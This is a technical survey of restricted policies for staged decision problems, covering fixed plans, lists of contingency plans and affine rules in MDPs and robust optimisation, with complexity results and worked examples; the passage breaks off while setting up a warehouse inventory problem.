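# Restricted policies for verifying long-horizon planning in AI systems

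## Staged decisions, policies and what it takes to check them

Many automated systems act in stages. A delivery robot moves, reads its sensors and moves again. A program that runs a warehouse places an order, receives the week's sales figures and places another. Verifying such a system before it is switched on means considering every course events might take and what the system would do in each. The number of courses multiplies with every stage, so designers often restrict the system to a family of simple behaviours that is small enough to search or regular enough to check, and accept that a better behaviour may lie outside it. Researchers in operations research, control theory, computer science and AI planning have studied how much performance this restriction loses, largely in separate literatures.

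### Plans and policies

A plan in the everyday sense is a list of actions written in advance. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, define a policy as a function from observable histories to actions. The history at a given stage consists of all earlier observations and actions, together with the newest observation. A policy that can depend on the history in any way is fully adaptive. A fixed plan is a very restricted policy in which the action at each stage doesn't depend on what the agent has observed.

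How much the difference matters depends on how well the designer can predict the effects of actions. Boutilier and colleagues point out that an agent has no use for observations if it starts from a known state and foresees every effect exactly. A fixed plan is then as good as any policy. This argument doesn't apply when actions can fail. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time, and building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. The fixed plan "dig, dig, build" produces a moat with probability 3/4, so it succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. A conditional plan that digs until there is a moat, but at most three times, and then builds succeeds with probability 0.46875. It also takes fewer actions,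 2.75 on average against 3. The higher success rate comes from the third attempt at the moat. A fixed plan of three digs and a build would also reach 0.46875, but it would always take four actions because it would keep digging even after there was a moat.

### How many policies there are

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of five stages and receives one of ten possible observations between consecutive stages. There is one possible observation history at the first stage, then 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 at the later stages, for a total of 11,111. A policy assigns one of the two actions to each history, so there are 2^11111 policies, a number with 3,345 digits. A sixth stage would raise the exponent to 111,111.

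*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives the general formula, which is doubly exponential in the number of stages. That formula includes the agent's own past actions in the history, and for the same numbers it yields 168,421 histories. The difference is harmless because a deterministic policy fixes its own past actions, so the extra histories never occur under any one policy.

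Restricting the policies greatly reduces their number. If the agent reacts only to the stage and the latest observation, it can face 1 + 4 × 10 = 41 situations, so there are 2^41 policies, about 2.2 trillion. If it ignores observations altogether, there are 2^5 = 32 fixed plans, few enough to check by hand.

### When the latest observation is enough

Cutting 2^11111 policies down to 2^41 can leave the best achievable value unchanged. The standard case is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the known probabilities of moving between states under each action, rewards or costs, and a horizon, which is the number of stages that count. The Markov assumption is that the current state contains all the past information relevant to the future. The agent sees the current state. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, which is the sum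 of the rewards of all possible histories, each weighted by its probability under the policy. Boutilier and colleagues note that under these conditions, with rewards that add up over the stages, the best action depends only on the stage and the current state, so the designer can discard policies that depend on anything else without loss.

The shortcut fails when the agent cannot see the state directly, which makes the problem a partially observable MDP (POMDP). *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) states that an optimal policy then typically depends on the entire history. The office robot that Boutilier and colleagues use as their running example illustrates this. In the mailroom, its sensor reports mail with probability 0.92 when there is mail and 0.05 when there is none. Suppose mail is initially as likely to be there as not, none arrives or leaves, and the robot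 checks twice. If both readings are "no mail", the probability that mail is waiting is 0.7%. If the readings are "mail" and then "no mail", it is 61%. The latest observation is the same in both cases, but the sensible next action probably differs.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

The probabilities that an MDP needs are often unknown. Robust optimisation replaces them with an uncertainty set, the set of all outcomes the plan must cope with, and judges a policy by its worst-case cost, the highest cost it incurs anywhere in that set. In *Robust Multistage Decision Making*, Delage and Iancu (2015) give the example of a man who owns a coffee stand in a hotel lobby. In units of 100 cups, he expects to sell one unit before nine o'clock and one unit after. Demand may exceed these figures, but by no more than one unit in total. Coffee costs $1 a unit at opening and $4 a unit at nine, and each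 unit of unmet demand costs $10. If he buys three units at opening and nothing later, his cost is $3 for every outcome in the set.

The general problem has the following form. Let z stand for everything uncertain, Z for the uncertainty set, and vₜ(z) for what the agent has observed by stage t. The agent fixes its opening decision x₁ before it observes anything, and for each later stage t = 2, …, T the designer must supply a function xₜ(·) that turns observations into a decision. Delage and Iancu state the problem as

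minimise, over x₁ and the functions xₜ(·), the maximum over z in Z of c₁(z)·x₁ + Σₜ cₜ(z)·xₜ(vₜ(z)) + d(z)

subject to aⱼ₁(z)·x₁ + Σₜ aⱼₜ(z)·xₜ(vₜ(z)) ≤ bⱼ(z) for every z in Z and every j = 1, …, J.

The terms c and d give the costs. Each of the J constraints limits a resource, where a is the amount that a decision uses and b is the amount available. Each of these coefficients is a constant plus a linear function of z. The problem is difficult because the unknowns are functions, rather than a list of numbers as in an ordinary optimisation problem. A solution must specify a reaction to each of the infinitely many observations that a continuous uncertainty set allows.

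Here too, knowing only the latest situation may not be enough to decide what to do. If the coffee stand sells two units before nine, at most one more sale can follow, but if it sells one, two more can. The owner therefore needs to know past demand as well as his current stock. Delage and Iancu show that for a general uncertainty set, the relevant state includes every past observation, so it grows with the number of stages. Current stock is enough when each stage's demand ranges over its own interval regardless of demand in the other stages.

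### Why the fully adaptive problem is hard

Delage and Iancu prove that solving this problem is NP-hard, even when the agent observes all of z before it decides and Z is a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a known NP-hard problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "v₁ or v₂ or not v₃", each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations. The problem is to determine whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true.

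We can turn such a list into a robust problem by giving each variable vⱼ a number zⱼ between 0 and 1. The uncertainty set is the cube of all vectors z of these numbers, which is a polyhedron. Each clause becomes the maximum of three terms, so "v₁ or v₂ or not v₃" turns into h(z) = max{z₁, z₂, 1 − z₃}. After observing z, the agent picks one number xᵢ for each clause i, which must be at least as large as each of that clause's three terms. The agent's objective is to minimize the sum of (xᵢ − 1) over all clauses. The objective and the constraints are all linear.

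The agent's best reply is the smallest number that the constraints allow, xᵢ(z) = hᵢ(z). The optimal worst-case cost is therefore the maximum over z of the sum of (hᵢ(z) − 1). No hᵢ exceeds 1, so this cost is never positive, and it is zero exactly when some z makes every hᵢ equal to 1. In that case each clause contains a variable whose number is 1, or 0 if the clause negates it, and reading these numbers as "true" and "false" satisfies every clause. Variables with numbers in between can take either truth value. Conversely, any satisfying assignment, written as ones and zeros, is a z with cost zero. The optimal cost is therefore zero if and only if the clauses are satisfiable, so a fast method for the robust problem would give a fast method for 3-SAT.

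The best policy takes one line to write down, but its worst-case cost, the maximum over z, is hard to compute. The sum is a convex function of z, so its maximum lies at a corner of the cube, where the cost is minus the number of false clauses. But a cube in m dimensions has 2^m corners. If the policy were linear in z, the same maximisation would be an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly. This is much of the appeal of affine policies (a constant plus a linear function of the observations).

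Adding stages makes robust problems harder, at least when the decisions are yes-or-no. *On the Complexity of Robust Multi-Stage Problems in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2022) treats robust versions of the travelling-salesman problem and two standard graph problems. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that starts at NP, and each level adds one alternation between "there is a decision" and "for every outcome". With K stages, these robust problems are complete for level 2K − 1, meaning they are among the hardest problems in that level, so each additional stage moves them up two levels. If the number of stages is part of the input, they are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (2026) extends the result to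 a large class of problems derived from NP.

### Finding, checking and bounding

It is easy to confuse three tasks when discussing restricted policies. Finding means searching a family of policies for its best member. Checking means establishing whether a given policy meets a requirement, such as keeping its worst-case cost below $5 or reaching the goal with probability above 0.4. Bounding means establishing a limit on the gap between a policy's performance and that of the best fully adaptive policy. Succeeding at one task does little to accomplish the others. For example, the best policy in a family may still violate the requirement, and a policy that meets the requirement may cost twice as much as necessary.

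The term "model checking" adds to the confusion. It means automatically computing whether, or with what probability, a model satisfies a stated property, but *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) also uses it for constructing an optimal strategy. In that field, a "model checker" therefore both verifies models and constructs strategies.

Checking a given policy on an MDP is comparatively easy because the policy removes all choice. Littman and colleagues pair every state of the world with every step of the plan. These pairs form a Markov chain, a system that moves at random with known probabilities, so the chance of success can be computed by working backwards. With no steps left, a pair's success probability is 1 if it is a goal and 0 otherwise. With k + 1 steps left, its success probability is the weighted average of its successors' probabilities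 with k steps left.

Restricting the policy can make a good one harder to find. When the description of the MDP lists every state, a computer can find the best unrestricted policy in polynomial time, which grows moderately with the size of the description. But Littman and colleagues prove that deciding whether some fixed plan of a given length exceeds a given success probability is NP-complete. This is because a fixed plan must use the same action in all the states the agent might be in, while an unrestricted policy can choose an action for each state separately. In their proof, chance selects one clause of a logical formula, and the plan's steps assign truth values to the variables. Since the plan cannot react to the selected clause, it succeeds with certainty only if its assignment satisfies every clause. When the description lists features of the states instead of the states themselves,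 the unrestricted problem provably needs exponential time in the worst case, but the search for a short fixed plan falls into a lower complexity class that most researchers believe is easier.

In robust problems, how hard a policy is to check depends on its form. Delage and Iancu check a piecewise linear rule against a constraint by maximising the amount by which the rule could violate it. This requires solving a mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers), which can be slow. If the maximum is zero or less, the rule satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, the solution identifies an outcome in which the rule violates the constraint, and a designer can use that outcome to repair the rule.

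Model checkers are large programs, so their answers can be wrong. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) developed certificates, which are short proofs that accompany a model checker's answer and that a much simpler program can verify. They proved the method sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, added certificates to the model checker Storm, and used them to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection.

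A certificate holds only for the model, however. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes probabilistic model checking as giving guarantees for all possible events in the system, where "possible" means possible according to the model. Suppose the owner of the coffee stand moves at nine to a different hotel, where demand can reach two units whatever he sold before. Having bought three units and sold two, he now has reason to buy one more at $4, which brings his cost to $7. The calculation behind the $3 guarantee was correct, but it assumed that strong sales early in the morning rule out strong sales later. If he had planned for the move, he could have bought four units at opening time for $4.

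### A two-sided bound on the loss

Let V be the lowest worst-case cost that any fully adaptive policy achieves, and let R be the lowest that any policy in the restricted family achieves. The loss is R − V. It cannot be negative, because the fully adaptive policies include every policy in the family. Computing the loss directly would require V, which the hardness results show is intractable to compute in general.

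The way round is to compute something below V. A relaxation is any change to the problem that can only lower its optimal cost, such as dropping a constraint, deleting outcomes from the uncertainty set or letting the agent see the future. If the relaxed problem has optimal cost L, then

L ≤ V ≤ R, and therefore R − V ≤ R − L.

A designer who has chosen the family and the relaxation well can compute both quantities on the right. When L is positive, the same reasoning shows that R/V is at most R/L. The argument also holds for policies that are not the best in their family, so any policy with worst-case cost C is within C − L of the optimum.

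For the coffee stand, we can compute the bound by keeping only one outcome, a demand of two units before nine and one after, and assuming the owner knows it in advance. His best choice is to buy three units at $1 each, so L = 3. The fixed plan also costs $3, so its loss is zero, and we can establish this without examining any adaptive policy. If he had bought only two units and nothing later, the worst case would have been $2 + $10 = $12, and the same L would have shown that plan to be within $9 of the optimum.

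The bound can also be too pessimistic. In another of Delage and Iancu's examples, a retailer places one order before learning a demand between 0 and 2. Each unit ordered costs 0.5, and each unit too many or too few costs 1. Ordering one unit gives the lowest worst-case cost, 1.5. There is nothing to adapt to, so the true loss from using a fixed plan is zero. A retailer who knew the demand would order exactly that amount and pay at most 1, so this relaxation gives L = 1 and a bound of 0.5. In general the gap splits into two parts,

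R − L = (R − V) + (V − L),

and only R − V is the fault of the restriction. A small gap proves that the restricted policy is nearly optimal. A large one may reflect a poor family or a poor relaxation, and the number alone does not settle which.

In *The Decision Rule Approach to Optimization under Uncertainty*, Georghiou, Kuhn and Wiesemann distinguish bounds of this kind, computed for one problem, from general bounds proved in advance for a whole class of problems. For the linear rules they study, they find the general bounds scarce and "at most indicative", and they obtain L for each instance from a dual problem. When the quantity of interest is a reward or a probability of success, the inequalities reverse, so the restricted policy gives the lower bound and the relaxation gives the upper one. Model checking has a close parallel in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular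 Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), where a pair of solutions to two linked linear programs brackets the highest probability of reaching a goal from each state. The distance between the two bounds is the duality gap.

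## A fixed plan and a short list of contingency plans

The smallest restricted family consists of fixed plans, which researchers in robust optimisation call static policies. A fixed plan is easy to check because it contains only one list of actions. For each constraint, we just need to find the outcome that comes closest to violating it. The owner of the coffee stand lost nothing by buying all his coffee at opening time, but in other problems a fixed plan can cost many times as much as necessary.

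### Shared and separate demand

Consider a company that supplies m sites. Site i will demand zᵢ units, and the uncertainty set Z contains every list of non-negative demands that add up to at most 1. Each delivered unit costs 1, and every site must receive at least what it demands. If the company can observe the demands first, it delivers exactly those amounts and never pays more than 1. A fixed plan must deliver a full unit to every site, because the whole unit of demand could appear at any one of them, so it costs m. With 50 sites, the fixed plan costs 50 times the most the company would pay if it observed the demands first.

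Now suppose that each site's demand can take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the other sites demand. The best fixed plan is the same as before and still costs m. But all the sites can now demand a full unit at once, in which case a company that reacts to demand also pays m, so the loss is zero. Reacting was valuable in the first case because high demand at one site meant low demand elsewhere.

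### When a fixed plan is optimal

Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, two of the founders of robust optimisation, found a general condition under which a fixed plan loses nothing. The uncertain quantities must divide into separate groups, one for each constraint, and the values in one group must place no limit on the values in another. An uncertain cost counts as one more constraint with its own group. The constraints must be linear, and the possible decisions must form a closed, bounded and convex set, as must the possible values of each group. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

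To see why this works, suppose that every fixed plan violates some constraint in some outcome. A standard minimax theorem then gives a finite list of constraint-outcome pairs, each with a positive weight, such that the weighted sum of the excesses (left side minus right side) is positive for every plan. If a constraint appears more than once in the list, we can replace its outcomes with their weighted average, because the constraint is linear. This leaves at most one outcome per constraint. Since the groups are separate, these outcomes can all occur together. No plan satisfies every constraint in that combined outcome, so even a fully adaptive policy would fail there.

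The last step fails when the two sites share demand. Each site's worst outcome is a full unit of demand at that site, but these two outcomes can't happen together.

The decisions must also form a convex set. Suppose a driver must choose between two roads, one of which takes z hours and the other 1 − z, where z lies between 0 and 1. Only the travel time is uncertain, so there is only one group. A driver who chooses in advance may need an hour, while a driver who knows z never needs more than half an hour. If the task were instead to move a shipment that could be split equally between the roads, the average travel time would be half an hour for every z, and the fixed plan would do as well in the worst case as a plan that depends on z.

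### A factor of 2 for symmetric uncertainty

For a large class of problems between these extremes, Bertsimas and Goyal (2010), in *On the Power of Robust Solutions in Two-Stage Stochastic and Adaptive Optimization*, proved that a fixed plan costs at most twice as much as necessary. The agent makes a decision x before it observes z and a decision y(z) afterwards, subject to

Ax + By(z) ≥ z for every z in Z.

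The decisions, their costs and the required amounts z are all non-negative, and only z is uncertain. The uncertainty set is symmetric, meaning it has a centre z⁰ such that the mirror image of every outcome z, 2z⁰ − z, is also in the set.

The proof is short. Because the mirror image is a possible outcome, it has no negative entries, so z ≤ 2z⁰ for every z in Z. Now take the best fully adaptive policy and look at its decisions for the centre, x and y(z⁰). They satisfy Ax + By(z⁰) ≥ z⁰. Doubling them gives

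A(2x) + B(2y(z⁰)) ≥ 2z⁰ ≥ z for every z in Z,

so the doubled decisions form a fixed plan that works in every outcome. The plan costs twice what the adaptive policy pays at the centre, and the adaptive policy never pays more than V, so V ≤ R ≤ 2V. The argument also works for whole-number decisions, since doubling keeps them whole. It can fail if the decisions have upper limits, such as the capacity of a warehouse.

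The factor of 2 is the best possible. If two sites share exactly one unit of demand, the centre is half a unit at each. The fixed plan delivers a full unit to both and costs 2, while a company that reacts to the actual demand always pays 1.

Bertsimas and Goyal also compare the fixed plan with the lowest expected cost of an adaptive policy. Suppose that the probabilities are symmetric too, so z⁰ is the average outcome, and that the later decisions can take fractional values. Averaging the adaptive policy's decisions over all outcomes gives decisions that are sufficient for z⁰, and doubling them gives a plan that is sufficient for every outcome. The plan's worst-case cost is therefore at most twice the adaptive policy's expected cost.

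The proof uses the centre only to show that no outcome exceeds 2z⁰. If Z contains some other point z⁰ such that every outcome is at most ρz⁰, the same steps give R ≤ ρV. In the original shared-demand set, where total demand is at most 1, any outcome has a site with demand of 1/m or less. Demand there could have been a full unit, so ρ must be at least m. For a closed, bounded and convex uncertainty set, ρ never needs to be larger than m. For each site, we can take the outcome with the highest demand there, then average these m outcomes. The average lies in Z, and its demand at each site is at least 1/m of that site's highest demand. Shared demand is therefore the worst case for a fixed plan in this class of problems.

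These bounds assume that only the right-hand sides of the constraints are uncertain. *A tight characterization of the performance of static solutions* (Goyal, Lu and Bertsimas, 2016) gives a tight description of the gap when the coefficients in the constraints and the objective are uncertain.

### A list of K plans

A company that can't recompute its deliveries after every observation may still be able to choose from a short list of plans. Bertsimas and Caramanis proposed this in *Finite Adaptability in Multistage Linear Optimization* (2010). The designer divides the uncertainty set into K regions and prepares one plan for each. The agent observes which region the outcome falls in and carries out that region's plan. In *K-adaptability in two-stage robust binary programming* (2015), Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann leave out the regions. Their agent prepares K plans, observes the outcome, and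 picks the cheapest plan that satisfies the constraints. Rezaei, Wei and Han (2026), in *Scalable Finite Adaptability via Polyhedral Partition and Learning*, note that the two formulations are equivalent, because any rule for picking a plan sorts the outcomes into regions.

Suppose two sites have a total demand of at most one unit. We can divide the range of the first site's possible demand into K equal intervals and make one plan for each. In the kth interval, the first site demands between (k − 1)/K and k/K, so the second demands at most 1 − (k − 1)/K. The plan delivers the maximum to each site, for a total of 1 + 1/K. The worst-case total is therefore 2 units with one plan, 1.5 with two, and 1.1 with ten.

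No other set of K plans does better. When total demand is exactly 1, a plan that delivers a to the first site and b to the second is sufficient only if z₁ lies between 1 − b and a, an interval of length a + b − 1. The K intervals must together cover the range from 0 to 1, so at least one has length 1/K or more, and its plan costs at least 1 + 1/K.

The company needs far more plans to achieve the same worst-case cost as the number of sites grows. With m sites, the same argument, applied to volumes, shows that a plan costing 1 + ε covers at most a fraction ε^(m−1) of the outcomes with total demand 1, so the company needs at least (1/ε)^(m−1) plans. For ten sites, it needs at least 512 plans to reduce the worst-case cost to 1.5 and at least a billion to reduce it to 1.1. An affine policy that delivers to each site what it demands costs 1 for any number of sites.

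Lists are more useful when the decisions are discrete. The driver with two roads needs only two plans, one for each road, to do as well as a fully adaptive policy.

### Checking the plans

If the designer specifies the regions, we can check each plan as we would a fixed plan, but we search for the worst violation of each constraint only within that plan's region. A similar calculation gives the plan's highest cost. When the regions are polyhedra and the constraints and cost are linear in z, each calculation is a linear program. With K plans and J constraints, there are K(J + 1) linear programs, which can be solved in parallel. The regions must also cover the whole uncertainty set, which the designer can ensure when constructing them.

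Without regions, we have to show that every outcome has at least one plan that works. A counterexample is an outcome in which all K plans fail, each possibly because of a different constraint. A direct search solves one linear program for each of the J^K ways to choose one violated constraint per plan. With five constraints and ten plans, that is 9,765,625 linear programs, compared with 60 if the regions are given. If only the cost is uncertain, a single linear program is enough. It maximises t over all outcomes, where t is at most the cost of each plan.

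### Why the regions are hard to choose

Suppose a plant may face any emergency on a finite list, and each plan sets the position of every valve in advance. Each valve must be open in one particular emergency and closed in another, and its position doesn't matter in the rest. A single plan can handle a group of emergencies unless some valve would have to be both open and closed. We can draw a dot for each emergency and, for each valve, a line between the two emergencies it affects. Three plans are enough exactly when we can colour the dots with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. This is the graph three-colouring problem, so grouping the emergencies is NP-hard even for three plans, although a proposed grouping is quick to check.

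With continuous outcomes, the designer must also decide where the boundaries go. The best boundaries and the best plans depend on each other, but optimising both at once leads to products of unknowns, which make the problem non-convex. *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Robust Optimization* (2017) describes earlier approximations that divide the uncertainty set into boxes. Within each box, they use a constant for whole-number decisions and an affine rule for the others. Exact methods remain slow. Rezaei and colleagues report that these methods reach a two-hour time limit on most instances of a standard investment problem with 30 projects, four uncertain factors and four plans.

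Adding plans doesn't always bring the cost close to that of a fully adaptive policy either. If a dial must exactly match an observed number between 0 and 1, each plan works for only one outcome, so no finite list covers them all. Convergence therefore requires some continuity condition. *Finite adaptability in two-stage robust optimization* (2023) gives two counterexamples to convergence and proposes an alternative continuity assumption under which the cost converges.

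### Polyhedral regions learned from examples

Rezaei and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for polyhedral regions. Suppose that moving the outcome by a distance ε changes the cost of any plan by at most Lε. They divide the uncertainty set into polyhedral pieces small enough that any two outcomes in a piece are within ε of each other, and for each piece they pick the plan with the lowest worst-case cost there. The fully adaptive policy's action at an outcome z would cost at most Lε more anywhere else in the same piece, and the chosen plan's worst-case cost in that piece is no higher than that action's. The list of chosen plans therefore costs at most Lε more than the adaptive policy in every outcome, and this gap goes to zero as the pieces shrink. Under a weaker condition, upper semicontinuity, the theorem guarantees convergence at each outcome separately, which doesn't imply that the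 worst-case cost converges.

The theorem's scope is limited because the model treats a violated constraint as an infinite cost. In the two-site problem, a plan that exactly meets the demand in one outcome has an infinite cost if demand is slightly higher. This violates both conditions, even though we saw that the cost converges to 1. The theorem also doesn't give the number of pieces needed, which can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities, as it does with ten sites.

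Their method for finding regions starts with a sample of outcomes and K initial plans. It assigns each outcome to the plan that handles it best, reoptimises each plan for its assigned outcomes, and repeats these two steps until the objective stops improving. It then trains a classifier, either a linear support vector machine or a decision tree, to predict which plan each outcome belongs to. Both types of classifier have flat boundaries, so they divide the whole uncertainty set into polyhedra, often more than K. Finally, the method solves a new robust problem for each polyhedron. Because this step protects against every outcome in the polyhedron, classification errors can worsen the plans' objective value but can't make the plans unsafe. An optional refinement alternates between adjusting the boundaries and adjusting the plans. For a finite number of plans, the method does not guarantee the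 quality of the regions.

The experiments compare four variants of the method with a heuristic from *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Robust Optimization*. The table covers the variant that uses the alternating procedure and a support vector machine, without refinement. Each number is an average over the instances of that size, for the best K between 2 and 10.

| Problem | What the percentage measures | New method | Earlier heuristic |
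|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, 100 nodes | Share of the gap between the fixed plan and the fully adaptive policy that the list closes | 15.4% in 108 s | 96.5% in 2,378 s |
| Investment, 50 projects | Increase in worst-case profit over the fixed plan | 85.1% in 21 s | 82.5% in 8,696 s |
| Project schedule, 151 tasks | Reduction in worst-case duration from the fixed plan | 1.9% in 10 s | 0% in 1.4 s |

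In the shortest-path problem, only the lengths of the roads are uncertain, so a single linear program finds the worst case for a list of routes. This favours the earlier heuristic, which closes more than 96% of the gap at every size. Refinement raises the new method's figure to about 30% on the largest graphs, but takes another 21 minutes.

In the investment problem, costs and profits depend on the four uncertain factors, and each plan must stay within a budget. The earlier heuristic does better with five projects, but the new method can handle 5,000 projects in 30 seconds. The comparison includes no results for the heuristic with 100 or more projects. It is unclear how much profit the lists still lose relative to a fully adaptive plan, because the fully adaptive problem was too difficult to solve.

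For the scheduling problem, we can work out the loss by hand. The project has m stages, each with two parallel tasks that last ξ and 1 − ξ. Across all stages, the values of ξ differ from 1/2 by at most 1/2 in total. A fixed schedule must allow a full unit of time for every stage, so it takes m. A fully adaptive schedule takes at most (m + 1)/2. The ratio is therefore 2m/(m + 1), just under the limit of 2 for symmetric sets. With 50 stages, full adaptation would reduce the worst-case duration by 49%, while the best of the four variants reduces it by 3.7%. With three stages, the reductions are 33% and 18%. Rezaei and colleagues report that refinement then adds another 52 percentage points, which is impossible if the figure uses the same scale.

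### One rule for each past observation

A company with records of past demand can use them to build its list of contingency plans. In *Two-stage sample robust optimization* (2022), Bertsimas, Shtern and Sturt study problems in which an agent makes a first decision, observes the outcome and then reacts, aiming to minimise the expected cost. The agent doesn't know the probabilities, but it has N past outcomes and knows the support, which is the set of outcomes that can occur. The method draws a small neighbourhood around each past outcome and prepares a separate affine rule for each neighbourhood. It then minimises the cost of the first decision plus the average, over the N neighbourhoods, of the worst-case cost of reacting. The list of contingency plans therefore grows with the data, and each plan is an affine rule instead of a fixed action.

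Bertsimas and colleagues proved that, as N grows, the optimal value converges to the lowest expected cost of any fully adaptive policy. The proof requires that the neighbourhoods shrink to nothing, that the optimal cost and the average size of the outcomes are finite, and that the set of best first decisions is non-empty and bounded. There must also be a first decision that leaves a feasible reaction to every outcome in the support. Finally, with that same first decision, some affine rule must work in the neighbourhood of each corner of the support. They couldn't find a problem that met all the other conditions and failed this last one, so they left open whether it was necessary.

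In *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?*, Dai and Ho (2026) showed that the last condition follows from the one before it under all constraints on the reaction if and only if the support is a simple polyhedron. In a simple polyhedron, the number of edges at each corner equals the number of dimensions. A cube is simple because three edges meet at each corner, but an octahedron isn't because four do.

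Suppose d edges meet at a corner in d dimensions. We can choose a point on each edge and a feasible action for each point and for the corner. Exactly one affine rule produces these d + 1 actions. Any outcome close to the corner is a weighted average of the d + 1 points, and the rule's action there is the same weighted average of the chosen actions. Since the constraints are linear, that action is feasible too.

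With more edges, the rule may have to satisfy too many requirements. Take a pyramid with its tip at (0, 0, 0) and its other corners at (1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1). The action is a single number that must be at least |z₁| and at most z₃ − |z₂|. Such a number exists at every point in the pyramid. The action must be 1 at (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1), so an affine rule must also give 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0, 1). But the action must be 0 at (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1), which have the same midpoint, so the rule must also give 0 there. The same contradiction occurs arbitrarily close to the tip, because shrinking the pyramid only scales the numbers. Dai and Ho give a different counterexample, in which seven edges meet at the origin. If the origin has a positive probability, it will eventually appear in the data, and the method then has no feasible solution.

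A common type of support limits each uncertain quantity to between 0 and 1 and their total to a budget Γ. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, this support is simple unless Γ is a whole number from 2 to d − 1. The shared-demand set, with Γ = 1, is therefore simple. When Γ is one of the excluded whole numbers, a tiny change in it makes the support simple. If the quantities can deviate in both directions, a small change in Γ helps only when Γ is close to d − 2 or higher.

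A support that isn't simple may still cause no trouble in a particular problem. Dai and Ho developed an algorithm that checks one corner in polynomial time. In a stock-ordering problem, the last condition held in all 24 instances, including those with supports that weren't simple, because the retailer can always sell nothing and pay the penalty for unmet demand, which is an affine reaction. The main obstacle is the number of corners. With ten products and a budget of 6.5, there were 107,520 corners, and each took about a millisecond to check.

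The condition failed in three of the twelve instances of another problem, in which a company moves stock between stores after observing demand. For one of these, with five stores and Γ = 2, Dai and Ho tried ten sample sizes from 2 to 1,024, and the method never found a feasible solution. They then reduced the budget Γ to 1.999 and moved each sampled outcome to the nearest point in the smaller set. With these changes, the method found feasible solutions at every sample size from 64 upwards, and their cost approached the reference value.

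This repair slightly changes what the company is protected against. The smaller set excludes the case where two particular stores both have maximum demand, which has at least a 20% chance of happening in the experiment. Each store can demand up to 20 units, so the plan may leave the two stores short by a total of 0.02 units. Raising the budget to 2.001 would also make the support simple, and it would exclude no outcomes. But the company can stock only 40 units in total, exactly enough for a budget of 2, so it could no longer meet every possible demand.

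## Linear ordering rules for a warehouse, where the restriction costs nothing in the worst case

An affine policy adjusts its actions to every change in what the agent observes, whereas an agent with a list of contingency plans can only switch between plans. Each action is a constant plus a weighted sum of past observations, such as "order 20 units plus half of last week's sales", and the designer fixes the constant and weights in advance. According to *Supermodularity and Affine Policies in Dynamic Robust Optimization* (Iancu, Sharma and Sviridenko, 2013), Charnes and colleagues suggested such rules in 1958 for stochastic programming, the optimisation of expected costs. Ben-Tal, Goryashko, Guslitzer and Nemirovski brought them into robust optimisation in 2004. Affine policies can be much worse than fully adaptive ones in general, but they achieve the same worst-case cost in a classic warehouse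 problem.

### From infinitely many constraints to a linear program

The general robust problem is infinite in two ways. Its unknowns are functions, and its constraints must hold for every outcome z in the uncertainty set Z. An affine rule removes the first difficulty. We replace each unknown function xₜ(·) with

xₜ(v) = pₜ + Pₜv,

where v is what the agent has observed by stage t. The unknowns are now the numbers in the vector pₜ and the matrix Pₜ.

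To remove the second difficulty, Delage and Iancu make two assumptions. The observations must be linear functions of z, and the coefficients that multiply the later decisions must be known in advance, a condition called fixed recourse. Each constraint then takes the form

λ₀ + λ₁z₁ + … + λₘzₘ ≤ 0 for every z in Z,

where each λ is a constant plus a linear function of the unknown numbers. Without fixed recourse, an uncertain coefficient would multiply a decision that itself depends on z, and the constraint would contain products such as z₁z₂.

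Suppose each zᵢ can take any value between lᵢ and hᵢ, whatever the others do. The left side is largest when zᵢ equals hᵢ for every positive λᵢ and lᵢ for every negative one. The constraint therefore holds for every z exactly when

λ₀ + Σᵢ [λᵢ(lᵢ + hᵢ)/2 + |λᵢ|(hᵢ − lᵢ)/2] ≤ 0.

The absolute values aren't linear, but we can replace each |λᵢ| with a new unknown ξᵢ and require −ξᵢ ≤ λᵢ ≤ ξᵢ. This leaves a finite number of linear constraints. For example, if demand d lies between 0 and 2, the order a + bd stays between 0 and U exactly when a + b − |b| ≥ 0 and a + b + |b| ≤ U.

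If Z is any other bounded polyhedron, written as the set of z with Dz ≤ e, then by linear programming duality the constraint holds throughout Z if and only if there is a vector y of non-negative numbers with Dᵀy = λ and λ₀ + e·y ≤ 0. Such a y is a certificate that anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

If the cost is linear too, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. Its solution gives a policy that satisfies every constraint in every outcome and a guaranteed limit on the worst-case cost. The program can fail to find a policy even when a fully adaptive one satisfies the constraints, because there may be no affine policy that does.

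### The warehouse

A retailer manages the stock of one product over T periods. At the start of period t she has yₜ units and orders uₜ more, which arrive at once and cost cₜ each. The order must lie between fixed limits Lₜ and Uₜ. Customers then demand dₜ units, so the next period starts with

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + uₜ − dₜ.

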